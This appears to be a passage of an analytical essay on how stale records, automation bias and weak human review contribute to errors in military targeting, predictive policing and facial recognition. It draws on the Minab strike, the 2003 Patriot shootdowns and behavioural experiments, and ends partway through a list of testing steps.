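*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts could not refresh every record, so they started with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. This order makes sense if the main worry is missing the enemy, because a missile launcher may have moved since it was last checked. It makes much less sense for avoiding civilian deaths, because a strike on a building that has changed hands hits whoever uses it now, while a strike on a launcher's old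 position may hit empty ground.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. Pentagon investigators found that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout, The New Indian Express reports. More reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same record.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and five reviewers each catch 90% of errors. If the reviewers use separate evidence and their mistakes are independent, a wrong record gets past all five once in 100,000 times, so almost certainly none of the ten goes undetected. If all five check the target against the same wrong record, all ten go undetected. A sixth reviewer with the same file would not help, but one with a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019 might notice the error.

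Two checks could have brought in such evidence. The first was target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine in which staff test the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it in this case. The second was Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one. According to The New Indian Express, nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

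### Human error, unheeded warnings or too much trust in software

The earliest accounts attributed the error to people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it probably reflected a common human mistake in war. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that a fixed site like the school would have come from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images and publicly available information. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more material than human-led systems.

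The first part of this account has held up well. No published evidence suggests that software generated the classification, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The claim that AI would have avoided the error is weaker, because Central Command had an AI system and the error still went uncorrected. Albergotti describes a procedure in which reviewers who notice an anomaly ask for a computer comparison of old and new images, but a reviewer who sees only the old image has no anomaly to notice, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

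Three people familiar with the matter told CNN that senior commanders disregarded alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If their account is right, alerts must have been common, because much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. An alert that appears on a large share of targets does little to help a commander choose which sites to hold back. This may explain why the commanders went ahead, but the number of alerts was also a reason to delay striking the fixed sites that nobody had checked.

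According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times, some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to stop looking for evidence against it, but here the staff seem to have trusted the absence of a warning. The absence of a warning is mild evidence that a target is sound only if the system checks the age and consistency of its sources, and a screen without warnings looks the same whether or not the system does this.

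Hindustan Times reports that Palantir denies responsibility for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because users can rely on software for something its maker never promised, even when it works as promised. After the attack came to light, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. The tools show that the company could build such a check, but not that it had earlier agreed to provide one. The system's written requirements and its users' training would show where the misunderstanding began.

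Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts can both be true if different people used different systems. Senior commanders may have known about alerts in the target-development platform, while more junior staff relied on Maven to produce its own. If they had all used the same system, the accounts would seem to conflict, because staff who were waiting for a warning would presumably have noticed one. Public reporting does not establish whether an alert about an old record stayed attached to the target when the record passed into Maven. If the alert was lost in that transfer, the loss was also a case of unconnected data.

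The accounts also have different implications for control. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had more control over the outcome than anyone else, because they knew that the records were unreliable and had the authority to wait. The lawyers and imagery specialists were also humans in the loop, but they had much less control because they did not know this decisive fact about the records.

Lawfare has argued that the presence of AI in the chain of decisions is not the problem, and holds the Defense Department responsible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) agrees that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but adds that such systems amplify existing failures. Arithmetic supports at least part of this. If the share of wrong records stays the same and software lets a force strike ten times as many targets,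 the force will strike about ten times as many wrong ones, even if nobody cuts the time for review. Here commanders chose to use the software to strike more targets, though they could have used the hours it saved to check each one more carefully.

Nearly all of this inside information comes from officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office or to a supplier. The Pentagon's findings would help settle the matter, but it has not published them. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. In October 2026, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reported that the investigation had been all but complete for months and that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.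 The Pentagon still described the inquiry as ongoing. A provision in a House defence bill would require the final report within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not start to run while the Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was unfinished.

The delay also affects later decisions, because any other record with the same flaw could stay in use in the meantime. In the last stage of a normal damage assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen found that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, while Central Command was restricting access to interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the assessment and that the two could not run at the same time. Another CNN source disagreed.

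### Crime records also measure police work

Police crime totals can mislead even when each entry is correct and recent. An offence enters the records only if a victim or witness reports it or an officer discovers it. A district with a higher total may therefore have more crime, more police, or residents who are more willing to report offences.

The share of offences that police record varies greatly by type. Police learn of most murders, and many owners report stolen cars because their insurers require it. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the records mostly show where officers stopped and searched people.

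Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested what a forecasting program would do with police records in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they built a synthetic population of the city from census data and used a national health survey to estimate how likely each simulated resident was to use drugs, given characteristics such as age, sex, income and race. Estimated drug use was fairly evenly spread across the city, but drug arrests in the 2010 police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white.

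Lum and Isaac then ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on the police records to see which squares of the map it would have marked for patrol on each day of 2011. It mostly chose areas that already had many arrests. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested both groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed patrols would raise recorded crime by 20 per cent in the marked squares and fed these extra records back into the program, it predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated there.

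This was a simulation, and no police force acted on its forecasts. The estimate of drug use depends on people answering a survey honestly, and on Oakland residents using drugs at about the same rates as people of similar age, income and race elsewhere. Drug use is also not quite the same as street drug crime, which neighbours do complain about. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they do not account for such a large gap between the even spread of drug use and the few dense clusters of arrests.

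### How a forecast feeds itself

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The police send their extra patrols to the first district because it has more recorded offences. Each round of patrols finds ten offences there that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and these added records lead the police to keep sending the extra patrols to the same district.

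| Rounds of patrols | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 5 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Crime has not changed in either district. After ten rounds, a police chief would see four times as many recorded offences in the first district as in the second, and all of them really happened. Testing the forecast against new records would make matters worse, because the forecast would appear correct every time. The program predicts crime in the first district, officers go only there, and so all the new offences are recorded there.

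Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records would stop the error from growing but would not correct it. If six of the next ten discoveries come from the first district and four from the second, the first district's share stays at 60 per cent indefinitely, although the correct share is 50 per cent.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) describes this process with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. The police draw a ball at random, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour, put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if they discover a crime. As balls of one colour accumulate, the police visit that neighbourhood more often and discover more crime there, which adds still more balls of that colour.

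If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with 60 balls for the first neighbourhood and 40 for the second, and each discovery adds one ball, the first neighbourhood's share will usually settle between 50 and 70 per cent. The share has no tendency to move towards 50 per cent. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime to discover, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent.

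Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair in which a discovery counts less when the police were already very likely to be in that neighbourhood. With two neighbourhoods, they add a ball for a crime discovered in the first only with a probability equal to the second's current share of the balls, and vice versa. Let *a* and *b* be the two shares, and *r* and *s* the chances that a visit discovers a crime in the first and the second. The average number of balls added per draw is then *a* × *r* × *b* for the first and *b* × *s* × *a* for the second. Both contain the product *ab*, so the additions follow the ratio of *r* to *s*, and the effect of the old patrol pattern fades.

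Reweighting works only if officers keep visiting both neighbourhoods, because there are no data to reweight from a place they never visit. It also assumes that officers look equally hard for crime wherever they go. If they search every teenager in one neighbourhood and drive through the other without stopping, *r* and *s* measure their habits as well as crime.

Defenders of predictive policing say that departments generally feed such programs burglaries and car thefts reported by victims, and leave out drug arrests. Using victims' reports makes the feedback loop much weaker, because a resident can report a burglary whether or not a patrol car is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it as long as the data also include offences discovered by patrols. Victims' reports are also incomplete, because people who distrust the police, fear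 deportation or expect nothing to happen call less often. Their district then looks safe and gets fewer patrols, which is unjust to the victims who live there.

Patrols may also deter crime, an effect that the example with 60 and 40 offences leaves out. If each round prevented as many recorded offences as it added, the first district's total would stay the same. Measuring this effect requires field trials.

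### Repairing the data

Expiry dates are the simplest remedy for old records. Staff could not use a target record or watchlist entry past a certain age until someone had confirmed it. According to CNN's sources, the Minab alerts were only requests for a new check, and commanders could proceed without one. An expiry date would block the nomination, or at least require a named officer to override the expiry and give a reason.

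This takes a lot of work. A database of 20,000 sites with a two-year limit needs 10,000 checks a year, or about 40 every working day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. Overworked staff may confirm records without looking at anything new. Staff had reviewed the Minab building repeatedly without correcting its entry, so the date on a record should show the age of the latest evidence rather than the latest review. Even with a strict limit, the database will not show a family that moved in last week or a clinic that nobody ever recorded.

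Linking databases might have helped most in Minab, since an analyst had already done the difficult part by noticing the changes. Linked databases need a shared site number, so that a note about a building reaches that building's target record, and a rule for conflicts. If one system lists a naval facility and another contains a note about a school, the cautious rule is to suspend the target until a person has resolved the conflict. Links can also spread mistakes, and an officer who sees one wrong entry copied into five systems may take it for five independent confirmations.

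Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, and Palantir's new tools have a similar purpose. These checks look for facts that would disqualify a target, whereas ordinary target development mostly gathers reasons to strike. Suppose a list of 1,000 records contains ten that are wrong, and the software catches eight of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones. Analysts would have about 58 cases to re-examine, a reasonable workload for a list that size, and eight of those would be real mistakes.

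Two wrong targets would still pass the check, and they would look safer because the search had found no problem. They would tend to be in places with poor maps and few websites. An enemy who learned of the check could also register an arms depot as a nursery, so a public listing can be a reason to look again but cannot prove what a building is.

Correcting for unrecorded crime requires a source that does not depend on the police. In victim surveys, researchers ask a sample of households which crimes they experienced, whether or not they reported them. In the example of the two districts, a survey might find about 100 offences in each. The police would then know that they had recorded 60 per cent of the offences in one district and 40 per cent in the other, and could correct the totals. They would have to repeat the survey after moving patrols, because the move would change the share of offences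 recorded in each district.

Surveys miss drug possession and other offences without a direct victim, and household surveys also miss people who have no home. Surveys are also too coarse for a map of small squares. In a city of 160,000 households, a survey of 2,000 reaches one household in 80, so a square with 200 households would supply two or three answers. The police can use the survey to correct the balance between districts, but not to decide which street needs a patrol on a given night.

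## Knowing the limits of the system and of its operator

Good records are little help if the operator trusts the software in conditions where it performs badly, or relies too much on their own check of it. An imagery analyst may know that a model performs poorly on snowy images but not that she misses a third of its mistakes by the end of a shift. A constable who is realistic about his ability to recognise faces may not know that the cameras perform worse at dusk.

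### Where performance drops

A system's operating conditions are the settings, inputs and uses for which it has been tested and approved. For a model that finds vehicles in drone video, they might cover the terrain, season, camera height and vehicle types. The software usually keeps running outside those conditions, and it may draw the same yellow box around a snow-covered rock as around a tank in the desert. The operator therefore has to notice when conditions have changed.

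Figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 suggest how much weather could reduce Maven's accuracy at the time. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. On a snowy day, the figure for Maven, whose training images came mostly from deserts, could fall to 30 per cent. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, also lists dense foliage and decoys as problems. It notes that accuracy can drop even in a desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The conditions in which the model works therefore need a more precise description than "desert".

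An average can hide a drop in accuracy under particular conditions. Suppose a model identifies 65 per cent of tanks in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow. If one test day in seven is snowy, the developer can truthfully report an average of 60 per cent. For a unit that has snow on four days in seven, the average will be 45 per cent, and the model will miss 70 per cent of tanks on the snowy days.

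The published figures do not include a false-alarm rate, so an analyst cannot work out how many of the boxes marked "tank" contain one. They also do not include soldiers' accuracy at identifying tanks in snow, which is presumably below 84 per cent as well.

How people and software share the work matters as much as how good each is. The figures here assume that the 2024 averages are accurate and that soldiers and software make mistakes independently. If soldiers look only at what the software has flagged, they confirm 84 per cent of the 60 per cent of tanks it finds, or about half of all tanks, which is fewer than either would find alone. If both search all the video and either can raise the alarm, together they find about 94 per cent, but with more false alarms. Armed forces buy such software because they have too much video for people to watch, so soldiers often end up looking only at what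 it flags.

More recent figures by condition do not appear to be public. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. The models have probably improved since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, or whether snow still affects performance. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. More strikes or looser rules could also explain the increase, so this is weak evidence that the software caused harm, though it is better evidence against confident claims that the software made strikes more precise.

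The number of people who need to know these limits has grown. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them will never meet a developer who could explain the system's limits in snow.

### When 90 per cent means 90 per cent

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that nine in ten detections marked 90 per cent are correct. To check this, a tester collects detections with the same score, finds out what each object was and counts how many detections were correct. No one can check calibration from a single case, because a wrong detection marked 90 per cent may be the one in ten expected to be wrong.

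Calibration, like accuracy, can hold on average but fail in the conditions an operator faces. The following invented example has 1,000 detections, all marked with 90 per cent confidence.

| Weather | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Snow | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The developer can correctly say that the scores are calibrated over the whole test. But in snow, three in ten detections are wrong, when the scores lead an analyst to expect one in ten.

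A change in the base rate also makes a model's scores miscalibrated. When the scores are calibrated, detections marked 90 per cent include nine real tanks for every look-alike. If the enemy then withdraws nine in ten of its tanks while the tractors and wrecks stay put, there will be only 0.9 real tanks for every look-alike, so a detection marked 90 per cent will have about a 47 per cent chance of being a tank, even if the model and the weather are the same.

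Calibrated scores can also be useless. If 1 in 100 alerts at a border is right, a program that marks every alert "1 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, but a guard cannot use it to choose whom to question first. A useful score has to separate likely cases from unlikely ones as well as match how often alerts are right.

An operator's confidence should also match her accuracy. An analyst who feels 90 per cent sure of her rejections should be right about nine in ten of them. Few analysts learn whether they are, because usually nobody checks what a rejected target actually was.

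### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, one British and one American, killing three crew members. The Patriot classified targets using hand-written rules. Two public inquiries examined how those rules and the people who relied on them failed in combination.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the aircraft began to descend, the crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. They received no reply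 and fired, following their rules of engagement.

The first weakness was the computer's classification rules, which were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The crew cannot tell from a missile icon how loosely the computer defines a missile.

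The missing reply seemed to confirm the danger. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the aircrew had no reason to use the procedures for flying without it. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The computer had counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so if the battery's crew took it as confirmation of the computer's classification, they counted the same evidence twice.

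The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and included little on false alarms. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the officers' skills in tracking the surrounding airspace.

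The crew also lacked information they could have used to challenge the icon. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry considered that a better view of the air campaign would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

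The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record over the whole war. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, intercepting eight and probably the ninth. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were supposed to trust it. The board said this would be necessary under heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

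Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But they engaged only nine missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. Crews most needed to know how far to trust a missile icon when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and they could not work that out from Patriot's reliability against missiles alone.

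Some of these limits were known before the war. The board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. It recommended repairing the IFF, sharing information better between air-defence systems and giving operators more oversight and control. Operator control depends on the other two improvements, because a crew with no IFF reply and no contact with the wider air defence would have had little reason to hold fire, even with full authority to do so.

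Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Crews need to know when to doubt the computer, because teaching them simply to doubt it would have helped in Kuwait but done harm in the Gulf.

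### Experiments on military advice

Automation bias is too much trust in a machine. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either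 extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

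The curve measures how much people relied on advice, including when they were right to change a wrong answer. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 per cent, when guessing would average 50 per cent. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to accept help from an adviser who may know better. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers to match the algorithm about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

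In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also been to university. To look for real mistakes, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

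Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent. They had also volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years later. The statistical adjustment allows for some of these differences but cannot separate the effect of attending West Point from the effect of the traits that lead people to go there.

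Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and take this as a sign that aversion is far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of all trials because the advice was right at random. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with advice from an algorithm, makes about 519 trials in total, and the published count is 516. The count therefore seems to include many people who kept an answer that the algorithm agreed with. The researchers also caution that they cannot tell distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

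Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible if the army's claims about testing are true.

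The design also left out errors of omission, because participants always answered before they saw any advice. In real use, the software often selects information first, and the operator sees only that selection. Staff at Central Command, for example, expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

### Experiments on faces and risk scores

Police and border staff usually see the machine's answer before they form their own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked more than 300 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw pairs already labelled with a verdict, supposedly from a computer or another person. A label of "same" made volunteers more likely to judge that the faces matched, whichever the supposed source. A constable who looks at two photographs because the software has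 matched them is therefore not giving a fully independent opinion.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is also harder than most people expect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. It picks a short list of similar faces from a large database, and a reviewer decides whether the applicant is among them. Participants made errors in more than half of the cases with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had far more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

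These faces were harder to tell apart than a random pair, because software that searches a large database returns the people who look most like the person in the search image. The reviewer therefore gets the cases that people judge least reliably. This applies less to an officer in the street, who can also ask for a name and a document.

Risk scores are harder to check than face matches. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants released before trial would miss their court date or be arrested again. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. They were more likely to raise their estimates in response to the score when the defendant was black, and to lower them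 when the defendant was white.

In a later experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that a risk score can also change how people weigh the considerations in a decision. Participants who saw a score became more sensitive to differences in risk when they decided whom to release, although a judge also has to consider the defendant's liberty. No participant in either study was a judge, and professionals who live with the consequences might take more care. The results for passport officers suggest that experience alone would not be enough.

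### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them, or 10 per cent, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 20, or 2 per cent of all outputs. If *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *c*).

This assumes the reviewer does not rely on the same faulty records as the system. If a share *s* of errors comes from a source the reviewer also relies on, the remaining error rate is *e*[*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)].

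| Share of errors from a common source | Errors caught out of 100 | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2% |
| A quarter | 60 | 4% |
| Half | 40 | 6% |
| Nine-tenths | 8 | 9.2% |
| All | 0 | 10% |

If half the errors come from a common source, even a perfect reviewer leaves 5 per cent of outputs wrong.

Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 of the errors. If the reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the correct outputs, that makes 45 false rejections. If the developer then improves the system until only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the same reviewer catches eight errors and wrongly rejects about 50 correct outputs, roughly six for every error caught. A commander who sees that record may well conclude that the reviewer is a nuisance.

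Reviewers will probably not keep catching 80 per cent of errors either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. If a better system cuts the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent but reviewers trust it so much that they catch nothing, 2 per cent of outputs are still wrong, the same share as before. If their catch rate only halves, to 40 per cent, 1.2 per cent remain wrong. Better software usually still reduces the total number of mistakes, but the reviewer contributes less to the result.

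Time also affects how many errors operators catch. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and can now process 5,000. If the same staff had to review them all, each target would get a fifth of the time. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

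A campaign can run well below its targeting system's capacity, however. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the US campaign in Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, a tenth or less of what Maven could reportedly process. At that pace, commanders could have allowed more time for reviews, but there is no public information on whether they did.

### Can human oversight make things worse?

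Legislators often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to check it. Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool because a person makes the final decision, and when the tool fails, the agency can blame that person instead of those who chose the tool.

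Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Some evidence suggests that people can be better reviewers than his argument implies. The facial examiners did much better than the passport officers, and the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also cite research which found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. The best example here of the value of extra time is the Patriot crew, who would probably have seen the computer change its assessment if they had waited, but that is one case, not an experiment.

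This evidence supports investing in reviewers, but it gives little support to a rule that merely requires one. A police force cannot cite evidence about specialist examiners to defend its use of reviewers who have had an afternoon's training. Some procedures also prevent good review. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. The officers who described Lavender said they had worked under such orders.

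Green's critique is weakest as a reason to remove the reviewer but keep the tool. Even a reviewer who catches only 20 per cent of errors reduces a 10 per cent error rate to 8 per cent, which matters a great deal to the people whose cases are corrected. But an agency that would not have used the tool without a reviewer has to compare that 8 per cent with the error rate of its previous method. If trained staff working without the software were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the promise of human oversight has made a worse system acceptable.

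To make that comparison, the agency has to measure how often its reviewers catch the system's errors. Real errors are usually too rare and too hard to confirm for this purpose, so the agency can plant known errors among the ordinary cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80 per cent, give or take 11 points. The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, including those that come from bad records, or the measured rate will be too high. An armed force would have to run such a test in exercises, because a false target that reviewers missed during live operations could get someone killed.

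## What verification and validation each show

Planting errors tests how well reviewers catch mistakes. An agency also needs verification and validation, which produce evidence about the software and about the whole procedure that leads from its output to an arrest or a strike. A system can pass one and fail the other, though engineers often group them as "V&V".

### The specification and the need

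Verification checks a system against its written specification, a list of testable requirements such as "answers within two seconds", and gives a pass or fail on each one. Validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs. The result depends on who uses it, where and for what, so the same software can be valid for one police force but not for a neighbouring one.

The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 is an example of a system that passes verification but fails validation. As far as the inquiry could tell, the computer applied its classification rules as written, so a tester who compared the software with those rules would have found nothing wrong. But the rules, under which a descending Tornado counted as a missile, were too broad for a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

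A system can also fail verification and still be useful. If the specification requires a face search to finish in two seconds and the software takes five, the software fails verification, but the delay hardly matters to a detective investigating a week-old burglary. In that case, someone should correct the specification.

Officials use several other words for checks on a system, and they sometimes offer one kind of check as if it were another.

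| Activity | What people learn from it | Example with facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Whether the design works and where it fails, while engineers can still change it | Engineers run a new algorithm on old photographs |
| Operational testing | Whether ordinary users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions | Constables use the cameras at a busy station on a wet evening |
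| Certification | Whether an authorised body accepts the system for a stated use | A senior official signs off one version at one threshold |
| Audit | Whether an organisation follows the law and its own rules | An inspector samples the records of past searches |

Developmental testing is used mostly for verification and operational testing mostly for validation, though each can contribute to both. Certification is a decision based on test results, so it can be no more reliable than those results.

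Audits are the easiest to mistake for tests. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces over the past year. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented lawful basis, used no more data than they needed in live deployments and had procedures for reporting breaches. A force could do all of that and still use an algorithm that often identifies the wrong person. Some academics use the word "audit" more broadly. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) is a tool that outsiders can use to judge whether police use of facial recognition is ethical and legal.

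Audits also have to take place. Police forces in England and Wales must check 1 per cent of their retrospective facial recognition records. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had checked the correct number and ten had checked more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none.

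### From a requirement to a system in use

Consider an invented unmanned boat that patrols a harbour, finds small craft with a camera and follows any that enter a closed zone. Its makers and the navy would go through roughly these steps, often returning to an earlier one:

1. Write the requirements. Nobody can test "follow suspicious boats". Testers can measure "detect a boat longer than five metres at a distance of 500 metres, in waves under one metre, on 95 of 100 approaches, and never go within 20 metres of a swimmer".
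2. Check the data. The training pictures need to include night, rain and the kinds of boat that use this harbour, with correct labels. Pictures of the same boat must not appear in both the training set and the test set, or the model will score well by recognising boats it has already seen.
3. Test the components. Engineers run the image model alone on the test pictures, and check the steering and the radio separately.
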